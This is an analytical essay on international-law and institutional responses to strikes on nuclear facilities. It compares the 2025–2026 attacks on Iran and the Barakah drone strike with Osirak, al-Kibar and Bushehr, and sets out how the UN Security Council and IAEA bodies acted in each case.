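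The sponsors asked for comments on the draft by the evening of Monday 23 June. That evening Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, which removed the most urgent reason for the resolution. The Council never voted on the draft. Reuters had expected the United States to oppose it, and an American veto would have defeated it.

The draft might have struggled to get the nine votes it needed even without the veto. Only five of the states on Galbraith's list were Council members. Other members could have supported a ceasefire without taking a position on self-defence, but the condemnation might have deterred some of them. The sponsors did not insist on a vote, so Britain, Denmark and South Korea never had to vote for or against the condemnation or abstain. The General Assembly, where the United States has no veto, did not vote on the strikes that summer either.

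### Why the outcome differed from 1981

In 1981 Iraq and the United States could agree on a resolution that condemned the raid on Osirak without imposing sanctions, because the raid was by an ally, Israel, and not by the United States. On 22 June 2025, any resolution condemning the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites would also have condemned an American operation carried out hours earlier, and the United States could veto such a resolution.

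The veto only partly explains the Council's response, though. From 13 to 21 June, Israel was the only state openly attacking Iran's nuclear sites, so the United States was in much the same position as in 1981. It had criticised Israel then for bombing Osirak before exhausting diplomacy, and it could have worked with other members on a resolution criticising Israel for attacking Iran two days before the next round of talks. Instead, it declined to condemn the attack and then joined it.

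The Council's failure to act is therefore weak evidence that its members thought the strikes lawful. Most of the governments that gave a clear legal opinion found the strikes illegal, while most of those that supported Israel or the United States avoided giving one. In 1981 the United States, Israel's closest ally, voted for a resolution that found a breach of the Charter. In 2025 several Western governments were no longer willing to say that such an attack breached it, but hardly any government other than the attackers argued that the strikes were lawful.

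## The IAEA's position on the strikes on Iran, 2025–2026

The IAEA's Board of Governors did not condemn the strikes on Iran either, although none of its members has a veto. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the Board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. Over the next fifteen months it adopted three more resolutions demanding Iran's cooperation, and the last referred the case to the Security Council.

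### The finding of 12 June 2025

The Board's complaint was mostly about old activities. Its resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), names three places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency had concluded that these sites belonged to an organised secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and it believed that Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018. Iran had cleaned up sites extensively and could not credibly explain the uranium particles inspectors had found.

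The Board found that Iran had breached its agreement by failing, since 2019, to cooperate fully and promptly over this undeclared material. The Board was also worried about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors were still checking, but it did not base the finding on that.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany had submitted the text. Nineteen states voted for it and eleven abstained, while Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. DW reported that two members did not vote and that Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment site.

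Iran has since accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. Its parliament considered the IAEA complicit in the strikes, according to Nuclear Engineering International. When the Board voted against Iran again in September 2026, Iran pointed out that Israel had attacked the day after the 2025 finding and warned against turning the agency into an instrument of war (LB.ua, *США провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану*, 2026).

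The finding probably did not cause Israel's attack, which Israel had apparently been preparing for a long time. The suspicion is still understandable, because the United States had helped write the resolution and bombed Iran ten days after the vote. The finding also made the strikes easier to defend politically, and Australia's foreign minister cited it when she supported the American bombing.

The Board's finding gave no state a right to use force. The Board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any. Even proof of diversion would have shown only that Iran had broken a treaty, not that it had carried out an armed attack.

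The Board also said that the doubts about Iran's programme raised questions within the competence of the Security Council, but it put off deciding when to report formally to the Council and endorsed the talks between Iran and the United States. Israel attacked before the Board had made that report, which might have led the Council to consider coercive measures.

### Reciting a rule and condemning a state

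On the morning of the attack, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board in his *Statement on the Situation in Iran* that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked, regardless of the context or circumstances", because an attack could harm people and the environment. He recalled resolutions 444 and 533 and quoted the General Conference's declaration that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities are unlawful. He repeated both points to the Security Council later that day.

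Grossi's statement that nuclear facilities must never be attacked covers every facility, even one making material for bombs, but he based it on safety and did not present it as a rule of law. The General Conference declaration he cited is about law, but it covers only facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes".

To condemn Israel under that declaration, Grossi would have had to say that the enrichment plant at Natanz was peaceful and that Israel had no valid claim to self-defence. He could hardly call Natanz peaceful, because he had just reported that the IAEA could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was peaceful. He also had no authority to decide whether Israel was acting in self-defence, which is a question of the law on the use of force. He recited the resolutions instead, reminding governments of the rule and leaving them to apply it.

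Grossi had a more suitable text available in resolution 533, in which the Conference said that the Security Council would have to act immediately after an attack on a *safeguarded* facility. Natanz was under safeguards whatever Iran intended to do with its uranium. Grossi mentioned the resolution but quoted its warning about radioactive releases, not the paragraph about the Council.

Grossi named the attackers but did not call their actions wrong or unlawful. On 13 June he spoke of a military operation "launched by Israel" and asked "all parties" for restraint. On 22 June, in *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, Grossi (2025) told the UN Security Council that craters at Fordow indicated American ground-penetrating munitions. Mohamed ElBaradei had been blunter about al-Kibar in 2008, when he criticised Israel's unilateral use of force.

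In his speech of 22 June, Grossi said that attacks on nuclear facilities "should never take place", but this time he did not declare them illegal. The omission probably means little, because the IAEA had repeated that declaration three days earlier in its *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025). Grossi recalled it again in a November 2026 report, reproduced in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

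### Why the Board acted differently in 1981

The Board never condemned the strikes on Iran, which is more striking than Grossi's caution because it had condemned Israel for the Osirak raid on 12 June 1981. On 16 June 2025, four days after its finding against Iran, the Board met in special session while Israel was still bombing the country. Grossi told the Board that, for the second time in three years, nuclear installations were coming under fire in a conflict between two member states.

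No member of the IAEA's Board of Governors could have vetoed a condemnation, so the Board's failure to condemn the strikes is better evidence of what its members wanted than the Security Council's failure to act. Either most Board members did not want to condemn the strikes, or those that did expected to lose a vote.

The target's record explains part of the difference from 1981. The IAEA was vouching for Iraq when Israel bombed Osirak, so the Board could treat the raid as an attack on its own inspections. In June 2025 the Board had just found that Iran was obstructing inspectors. Still, Natanz and Fordow were inspected sites, and inspectors had checked Iran's most highly enriched uranium a few days before the attack, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)*. The Security Council had argued in 1981 that bombing an inspected site endangers the whole safeguards system, and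 that argument applied to Natanz and Fordow too.

### What inspectors can no longer verify

The strikes halted inspections. The agency stopped verification when the bombing began, and at the end of June 2025 it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He was probably right, because Iran was still a party to the NPT, which requires such an agreement. But Iran then required its Supreme National Security Council's approval for inspections, as JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* reports.

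On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an understanding in Cairo on how inspections would resume, including at the bombed sites. Inspectors returned to most of the undamaged facilities but to none of the damaged ones. In November, after another critical Board resolution, Iran notified the agency that the understanding was over, and Araghchi said that the United States and the three European governments had "killed" it. But Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, notes that Iran had already called the understanding void and, according to the agency, had taken no steps to carry it out.

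The main worry is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent normally used in weapons. According to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* (2026), Grossi said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one. Davenport adds that Iran could in theory use the material without enriching it further, but that the device would be large and unwieldy.

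The IAEA has not seen Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025. Some of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan, and Grossi reported on 22 June that the tunnel entrances appeared to have been hit. A year later, the agency told member states that it "cannot provide any information" on the uranium's size, composition or whereabouts, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

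Inspectors say they have lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of counts, seals and camera footage that shows them that nothing has gone missing. Even if Iran opened every site now, they would have to rely partly on its account of what it did with the uranium during the gap in the record.

The IAEA also knows very little about Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant just before the war, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. In November 2025 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

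The IAEA's access worsened after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. By November, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). The agency's report that month acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", but said the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted no material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

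The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, which set back any weapons programme. But the attackers also lost the best independent source of information about the material such a programme would use. A government that cannot locate this material has a new reason to strike on suspicion.

### From the finding to the Security Council

The same four Western governments sponsored all three later resolutions. On 20 November 2025 the Board told Iran to report without delay on its uranium and its bombed facilities. Nineteen states voted in favour, twelve abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against.

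On 10 June 2026 the Board said it deeply regretted Iran's failure to remedy its noncompliance over the past year. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, and the Board again did not report Iran to the Security Council. The United States, one of the sponsors, had carried out air strikes on Iran early that morning.

On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to ask Grossi to report its resolutions on Iran to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to Rudaw. The Board had last referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006.

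The Board's elected members change only after the General Conference each September, so the same 35 states sat on it for all three votes. The Times of Israel reports that one of them did not vote in June because it was in arrears. Support among them for pressuring Iran therefore grew during a year in which the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites for a second time. This does not show that support for the bombing grew, just as the 2011 vote against Syria did not show approval of the raid on al-Kibar.

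The referral has changed little so far. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). When the Council met on 27 October, Grossi again asked Iran for access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

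Iran also says the Board exceeded its powers. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with Security Council resolutions as well as with its safeguards agreement. Iran, Russia and China argue that those resolutions lapsed in October 2025, when the Council resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal expired. The Western governments say the resolutions are in force again because the UN sanctions on Iran returned in September. Even if Iran is right, the noncompliance finding stands, because it is based on Iran's safeguards agreement.

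### Iran's search for a text against attacks

At the General Conference in September 2025, Iran submitted a draft resolution with Russia, China and several other states that strongly condemned the June attacks as "deliberate and unlawful". The draft also said that all states must refrain from attacking or threatening peaceful nuclear facilities in other countries, according to Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure*.

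Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, withdrew the draft resolution before a vote. He said that many members had told the sponsors they were under "severe pressure and intimidation from the United States", according to EWN's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* (2025). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had complained that week that Washington was using its influence over the IAEA's budget. The American delegate, Howard Solomon, replied that the draft "painted a deeply inaccurate picture" of events, according to Manila Bulletin's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* (2025).

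Iran's account is plausible, because the United States had stopped paying into the agency's budget in 1982 after the Conference rejected Israel's credentials. But nobody can tell how many of the states Najafi mentioned would have supported the draft. The withdrawal spared undecided governments from taking a position, as with the ceasefire resolution that Russia, China and Pakistan drafted in the Security Council.

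Najafi said that Iran would return to the matter in 2026. By then the dispute also covered strikes near working reactors during the second war. Iran asked for an agenda item on prohibiting attacks on safeguarded, peaceful facilities, and argued that such attacks breach the UN Charter's ban on force and the IAEA Statute. American efforts blocked Eslami's planned speech to the Conference, according to Mehr News Agency's *Barring Iran nuclear chief violates sovereign rights*.

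Iran does not appear to have brought a resolution on the attacks to a vote. Instead, it joined fourteen other countries in a statement calling for a clear prohibition of such attacks (Tehran Times, *15 nations call for ban on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities*). Brazil, Indonesia, Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa signed it, so the statement had broader backing than the previous year's draft. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey did not, although all three had condemned Israel's attacks on safeguarded sites in June 2025.

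The signatories warned that silence could normalize such attacks. Statements like this have some legal value even when they change nothing in practice, because they make it hard to claim later that these governments acquiesced.

Russia's mission in Vienna said that the Conference failed that week to adopt any of the five resolutions it customarily passes to set the agency's priorities on safeguards, safety and other work, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The Conference did adopt some contested texts by vote. One, which received 63 votes in favour, called for Russia's withdrawal from the Zaporizhzhia plant, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Sybiha*. Another, proposed by Egypt, called for safeguards on every nuclear facility in the Middle East, including Israel's, and passed by 112 votes to none with 9 abstentions, Al-Shorouk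 reported.

### Double standards and the agency's mandate

Iran's First Vice President, Mohammad Reza Aref, called the September 2026 referral "the epitome of double standards". Iran objects that the Board keeps demanding access to bombed sites without mentioning who bombed them, and that Grossi has never condemned the attacks. The usual reply is that the IAEA's job is to verify where nuclear material is, regardless of who is to blame for the war. Corinne Kitsell, the British ambassador, told the Board in November 2025 that its resolution asked for "no more than what Iran is already legally obligated to provide".

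The reply is a fairly good defence of Grossi. He has no power to decide who has acted in self-defence, and he has also tried to describe the dangers at Zaporizhzhia without ruling on the war in Ukraine. On Iran, he went as far as restating the rule that Israel and the United States were accused of breaking.

The argument that the IAEA's mandate is limited to verification is weaker for the Board and the General Conference. The Board condemned Israel in 1981, and both bodies have told Russia to leave Zaporizhzhia, which they could not have done under so narrow a mandate. The cases do differ, since Iraq had a clean record with inspectors in 1981 and Russia has occupied a working power station for years. Those differences may be good reasons for the Board not to condemn the strikes on Iran, but they do not show that it lacked the authority to do so.

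Iran goes too far when it treats the attacks as a general excuse for refusing inspections. It must account for its uranium whether or not Israel or the United States obeyed the Charter, and in November 2026 the four Western governments said that no technical obstacle to access remained. Its fear of further attacks is harder to dismiss, because the reports the Board requested in November 2025 were to include the location of its enriched uranium. The United States sits on the Board, and in 2026 President Trump said he was ready to strike another underground site near Natanz.

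## The 2026 war on Iran and the strikes near working reactors

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire of June 2025, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Americans called the campaign Operation Epic Fury and the Israelis called it Roaring Lion. Strikes at the start of the war killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at targets across the Middle East, including in several Gulf states that had not attacked it.

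### How the second war differed from the first

In June 2025 the United States bombed three nuclear sites and told the Security Council that it had aimed only at Iran's nuclear programme. Its aims in 2026 were much wider. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) lists them as destroying Iran's offensive missiles, its missile production, its navy and "other security infrastructure", and ensuring that it never has nuclear weapons. Self-defence permits only the force needed to stop an attack, so a lawyer defending these aims has to show, for example, that destroying the navy was necessary to stop one.

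Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, also wrote to the Council that weakening the Iranian regime might help Iranians free themselves from it, according to *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026). Sa'ar presented this as a possible side effect of removing a threat to Israel, which was prudent because Article 51 gives no state a right to replace another's government.

The nuclear danger had receded by then. The strikes of June 2025 had destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, and shortly before the new war Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was "not enriching right now". Inspectors had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, which was cause for alarm, but a government that does not know where the uranium is would struggle to prove that an attack using it is imminent.

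Israel had killed Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists in 2025, but killing Khamenei, the head of state, raised a further legal problem. In AP's *US and Israeli attacks on Iran put further strain on international law*, Marko Milanovic said that assassinating another country's head of state in peacetime clearly violates international law. In wartime, he said, leaders who belong to the armed forces are combatants like any other members. Israel's official position was that an armed conflict was already under way when it struck Khamenei. Even if that made him a lawful target, Israel would still have needed a right to use force against Iran.

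### The letters of 10 March

Iran invoked its right of self-defence in a letter to the Security Council before the Council met on 28 February, according to Security Council Report. The United States and Israel sent their Article 51 letters on 10 March, ten days after they attacked, although the Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence immediately.

By then American officials had offered several explanations. At the meeting on 28 February the American delegate said his country would ensure that Iran "never ever can threaten the world with a nuclear weapon", according to the UN Security Council summary. That aim has no time limit and does not depend on an imminent attack. The crossroads essay in Just Security lists three other explanations. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, treated 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. President Trump claimed that Iran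 was going to attack first. Rubio suggested that Iran might have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, but later backed away from this.

Rubio's explanation would have been an odd basis for self-defence, because the danger he described depended on an attack by an American ally, which Washington could have tried to prevent.

In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Waltz called the campaign "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that his government had reported in June 2025. He claimed individual self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel. He also wrote that any analysis of imminence must consider Iran's "decades" of malign conduct, starting with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979.

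A state's past conduct is relevant to imminence because it helps show whether the state's threats are serious, and Wilmshurst would weigh it too. But Waltz used Iran's past conduct in place of evidence that an attack was coming. He also cited Iran's missile and drone attacks on civilians across the region, which he called ongoing. Iran launched that wave of attacks after 28 February, so it could not have justified the decision to go to war.

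Waltz wrote that Iran was building missiles to overwhelm air defences and so shield its efforts to "reconstitute" its nuclear programme. The danger he described was several steps away, because Iran would have had to finish building the missiles, rebuild its enrichment plants, make a weapon and decide to use it.

In the letter as Meletis quotes it, Sa'ar argued that if Israel had waited, it would soon have lost any chance of "effective defensive intervention" against Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. He had also written of a last chance to act in June 2025, but Israel can answer that its first campaign restored that chance and Iran was taking it away again. The Israeli Prime Minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed that Iran was renewing its programmes at new sites that bombs could not reach. If true, this explains why Israel would have lost its chance to strike by waiting, which Sa'ar's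 2025 letter did not explain. It does not show whether Iran had decided to attack.

### Finucane's critique

Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who had helped draft such letters, finds the American letter unconvincing in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. He first objects that Waltz confused humanitarian law with the law on the use of force. An existing armed conflict does not prove that a state had a right to start or resume the fighting. He points out that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

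He also denies that the United States and Iran were still fighting in February. The American defence secretary had said in June 2025 that the bombing led to a ceasefire and the end of the war. When the United States attacked again, it sent Congress a new notification and the Security Council a new letter, as one would expect for a new use of force.

Finucane finds no armed attack of the kind that Article 51 requires. Waltz did not specify an Iranian attack on Israel, and he listed attacks by Iran's allies without explaining why the law should treat those attacks as Iran's own. Any right of self-defence created by the 1979 hostage crisis ended long ago. The United States did not cite the events of 1979 to justify its actions when its forces fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988.

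Finucane's fundamental objection is that the attack was unnecessary. Waltz wrote that peaceful measures had "once again been attempted and exhausted", but the Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. Finucane adds that the timing reportedly depended on an opportunity to kill Khamenei. If so, that opportunity explains why the attack came on 28 February, but it did not make force necessary.

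Finucane also quotes an American legal position on Osirak that went further than Jeane Kirkpatrick's 1981 speech to the Council, which mainly faulted Israel for not exhausting diplomacy. In it, the United States objected that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or planned an attack, and said that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another" was not sufficient reason to use force. This position strengthens the case that Washington once rejected preventive force in principle, and it is very hard to reconcile with bombing Iran to stop it from rebuilding a capability.

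He is less persuasive when he attributes the war to Trump's wish for another military spectacle after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January. He may be right about the motive, but a state with a bad motive can still have a right to defend itself, and his legal argument doesn't depend on this claim.

### An argument that no longer needs imminence

On 21 April Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, published a longer defence of the war. He said that the United States was fighting at Israel's request, a claim that was not in the 2025 letter, and that the campaign was only the "latest round" of a conflict that had lasted for years. According to Lewis and Zengerle, he concluded that there was no need to assess whether an Iranian attack was imminent.

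Rubinstein had argued, citing a speech by an earlier Legal Adviser, Brian Egan, that a state in an ongoing conflict need not keep reassessing whether its use of force is necessary and proportionate. In *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, published in Just Security, Finucane replied that Egan's claim was narrower. It concerned imminence in conflicts with armed groups, and applied only where the original resort to force was lawful and hostilities had not ended. Trump had declared an "Official END" to the 2025 war, and that October the State Department listed it among the wars he had ended.

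The threshold for an international armed conflict is also extremely low. The capture of a single soldier may be enough, according to ICRC commentaries that Rubinstein himself cited. If such a conflict removed the need to justify later attacks, a border incident could allow a state to bomb a nuclear programme years later.

Rubinstein mentioned Iran's missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024, which are better evidence of an armed attack than anything in Waltz's letter. Finucane answers that both followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials or allies. The events of 2024 also do not show that an attack was still under way in February 2026, and Finucane notes that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States since the June 2025 war.

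### Governments that set the law aside

In June 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres avoided saying that the United States had broken the UN Charter. AP reported that on 28 February 2026 he told the Security Council that the American and Israeli strikes violated international law, including the Charter, and condemned Iran's retaliation for violating its neighbours' sovereignty. Because AP was paraphrasing him, it is safer to treat this as a report of his position than as a precise legal finding.

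Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, as did Ukraine, Albania and NATO's Secretary General. Their support was political.

Germany's Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect", and that this was not the time to lecture allies whose goals Germany shared. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said international law "isn't the only framework you can apply". Japan and New Zealand likewise supported the aims without judging the legality.

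Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, was more candid, acknowledging that the way the operation was conducted did "not comply with the norms". But he said one had to weigh this against reality, and called the attack justified for global security. The defence minister, Theo Francken, called it "absolutely justified" and left the legal question to lawyers.

None of these ministers claimed that Article 51 allowed the attack. A government can excuse a breach of the law without saying that the law permits it, and a state that later carries out a similar attack cannot cite that excuse as legal authority. Merz's remark is therefore evidence that Germany did not want to enforce the rule against its allies, but not that Germany thought the rule had changed. Prévot's remark is evidence that the old rule still applied, and it is more useful because he sympathised with the attackers.

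Governments that decline to apply a rule leave the law unchanged but make it easier to break. The crossroads essay suggests that some governments treated the attack as illegal but legitimate, partly because Iran had killed many thousands of protesters in January.

Spain was the first EU member to reject the operation strongly and explicitly. It also restricted military cooperation with the United States, and Trump threatened it with sanctions. A legal position is better evidence of what a government believes when the government maintains it despite harm to its own interests. Italy later also rejected the operation's legality. France criticised the legality too, but blamed Iran for the wider escalation.

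China and Russia condemned the attack outright. The African Union condemned both the American-Israeli operation and Iran's response to it, so its position is harder to dismiss as support for one side. The crossroads essay warns against relying too heavily on condemnations as evidence of principle, because some states that condemned this war had not condemned Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

The UN Security Council's first action concerned Iran's retaliation. Its *Resolution 2817 (2026)* of 11 March responded to a complaint Bahrain had submitted on behalf of the six Gulf monarchies about Iranian missile and drone attacks.

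Iran rejects the resolution as one-sided because it does not name the United States and Israel as the aggressors, according to Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade*. The United States would have vetoed any resolution that did so.

### Bushehr

Iraq bombed the Bushehr nuclear plant in the 1980s, while it was under construction. By 2026 the plant was operating, so a serious hit could have released radiation over a wide area. In a letter published by its Mission to the UN, Iran reported that an attack on the evening of 17 March hit a structure 350 metres from the plant. Iran blamed the United States and Israel, and said they had also bombed the enrichment site at Natanz on 1 and 21 March.

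Araghchi (2026), Iran's foreign minister, complained again in April about repeated strikes near Bushehr. He also reported 27 March attacks on a heavy-water plant at Khondab and a uranium-processing site at Ardakan. In his view, the strikes breached Security Council Resolution 487, several IAEA resolutions and Article 56 of Additional Protocol I.

Resolution 487 and the IAEA's resolution 443, which records Israel's promise to spare peaceful facilities, concern Israel's conduct, so they help Iran less against the United States. Article 56 covers a working power station but binds none of the three countries, so Iran must rely on the customary duty to take particular care. Whether a strike 350 metres away met that duty depends on what the structure was used for, how accurate the weapon was and what else it might have damaged, such as the plant's power supply.

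### Barakah

On 17 May a drone hit Abu Dhabi's Barakah nuclear power plant, which supplies about a quarter of the United Arab Emirates' electricity. The drone set fire to an electrical generator outside the inner security perimeter. The Unit 3 reactor lost off-site power and relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal. Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) describes this as the first known case of a military attack cutting off-site power to an operating commercial reactor.

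Emirati defence officials said the drones had come from Iraq, which pointed to militias backed by Iran. Nobody has independently verified who was responsible.

The international response was fast and unusually clear. Guterres said that attacks on nuclear installations were "a violation of international law and must be condemned", according to UN Geneva's *UN underscores protection of nuclear sites following drone strike on Emirati plant*. At an emergency Security Council meeting on 19 May, IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned that a direct hit on a reactor or its spent fuel could release very large amounts of radioactivity, and that cutting the power supply could lead to a meltdown. On 26 May the Council condemned the strike "in the strongest terms" as a "flagrant violation of international law".

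The Council has not condemned the strikes near Bushehr in this way. The facts partly explain the difference. The Barakah drone hit equipment at the plant and forced a reactor onto emergency power, whereas the strike Iran reported on 17 March landed outside the reactor. Strikes hit Natanz, Khondab and Ardakan directly, but these are not power stations, and attacking them carries much less risk of a large radioactive release. The Emirates had also not attacked Iran, and nobody suspected Barakah of serving a weapons programme.

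Politics explains at least as much. No government claimed responsibility for the Barakah strike or pleaded self-defence, so the Council could call it illegal without rejecting anyone's legal argument. Members could also agree on the law more easily because they did not have to decide whether the attacker was Iran, a militia acting for Iran or a militia acting alone. At Bushehr, the accused included the United States, which has a veto.

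Grossi drew less of a distinction between Bushehr and Barakah. He named them together, along with Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine and Kursk in Russia, and said that humanitarian law protects nuclear power plants. Guterres spoke more broadly of nuclear installations, which would include Natanz if taken literally.

### Darkhovin and the unfinished war

A memorandum in June did not bring a lasting settlement, and fighting resumed in July. On 19 July an attack hit Darkhovin, an unfinished nuclear power plant in south-western Iran. As with Bushehr in the 1980s, the special protection for power stations does little to protect an unfinished plant, but Darkhovin is still a civilian object unless it contributes to military action.

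The IAEA's members said in resolution 533 that the Security Council would have to act immediately if a safeguarded plant were attacked, even an unfinished one. The Council acted within days over Barakah, which shows that it can move quickly when its members want to. In November, Iran was still asking for an unequivocal condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to Tehran Times' *Iran calls for condemnation of US-Israeli attacks on peaceful facilities*.

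The Council has also been unable to act against Iran's nuclear programme. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (Massoud, 2026) reports 11 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions, so the draft would have passed without the vetoes.

By November there was still no settlement. According to Mehr News' *Tehran denounces Washington’s unprovoked attack against Iran*, Iran told the Council that month that the United States was blockading its ports and that Trump had threatened on 8 November to destroy 38 bridges within an hour. Iran demanded an end to the blockade and guarantees against further attacks, and said it had acted in self-defence throughout. If the attack of 28 February was unlawful, Iran has a strong self-defence claim for its strikes on American forces taking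 part in the war, but self-defence does not excuse attacks on civilians in the Gulf.

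## What separates condemned strikes from tolerated ones

The Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Osirak within two weeks, but it has never condemned an attack on a nuclear site in Iran. One explanation is that governments object when a state bombs a reactor under inspection but tolerate the bombing of a secret one. The table lists the main strikes so that we can test this explanation against others.

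A strike counts as condemned here only if the UN Security Council, the IAEA's Board or its General Conference formally condemned it. Governments did not necessarily approve of the other strikes. For example, dozens called the 2025 strikes on Iran unlawful, although none of those three bodies did.

| Strike (attacker) | Declared and under safeguards | Noncompliance finding before the strike | War already under way | Attacker acknowledged it | Victim sought condemnation | Veto held by attacker or ally, and its use | Result in the Council | Result in the IAEA |
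|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, 1980 (Iran) | Yes | No | Yes | Responsibility disputed at the time | No | None held | None | None |
| Osirak, 1981 (Israel) | Yes | No | No active fighting | Yes | Yes | US opposed sanctions, not condemnation | Unanimous condemnation | Board and Conference condemned it |
| Bushehr, from 1984 (Iraq) | Not at first; Iran reported nuclear material there in 1987 | No | Yes | No, Iraq denied it | Yes | None held | No condemnation | Board left it off the agenda in 1984 |
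| Tuwaitha, 1991 (US-led coalition) | Yes | No | Yes, with Council authority | Yes | No | Held, not needed | None | Board did not discuss it |
| al-Kibar, 2007 (Israel) | No | No, it came in 2011 | No active fighting | The strike in 2007, the target in 2018 | Barely | US held one, not needed | None | No condemnation |
| Iran, 2025 (Israel, US) | Yes, the main sites | Yes, the day before | Disputed | Yes | Yes | US held one; no vote on the draft | No resolution | No condemnation; Conference draft withdrawn |
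| Iran, 2026 (Israel, US) | Yes, but with inspections restricted | Yes, in June 2025 | Disputed | Yes, the campaign | Yes | US held one; no known vote | No condemnation | No condemnation; Board referred Iran to the Council |

Osirak is the only strike in the table that any of these bodies condemned, yet writers on the subject often treat it as the norm from which later reactions declined. Karimi, for instance, sees condemnation diminishing between 1981 and 2025. His five cases include the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but not the wartime attacks on Tuwaitha and Bushehr. Adding those attacks makes the decline much less clear, because governments had ignored a raid on Tuwaitha eight months before they condemned Israel for bombing the same site.

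### Does safeguards status predict condemnation?

Osirak and al-Kibar fit the safeguards explanation well. Iraq had declared its reactor and let inspectors in, and the Security Council said in Resolution 487 that the raid threatened the whole safeguards regime. Syria had not declared its reactor, and hardly anyone protested the strike on it. The argument still has force, and Dawn's *What the attack on Iran's nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* calls the bombing of supervised facilities an assault on the safeguards system.

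Four of the five strikes that clearly hit safeguarded sites drew no condemnation, so safeguards alone were not enough to bring it about. Bushehr offers some further evidence, because the plant's status changed while the attacker, the victim and the war stayed the same. Iran told the IAEA in February 1987 that it had moved nuclear material to the plant, Iraq attacked again that November, and the agency still did not condemn the raids. This evidence is weak, since the war may have mattered so much to other governments that nothing about the plant could have changed their response.

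Even in the case of al-Kibar, Syria's breach of its safeguards agreement cannot explain why most governments were silent at first, because they could not yet have known about it. The IAEA Board did not find Syria in noncompliance until June 2011, almost four years after the strike. The breach better explains why governments stayed silent after the CIA briefing of April 2008.

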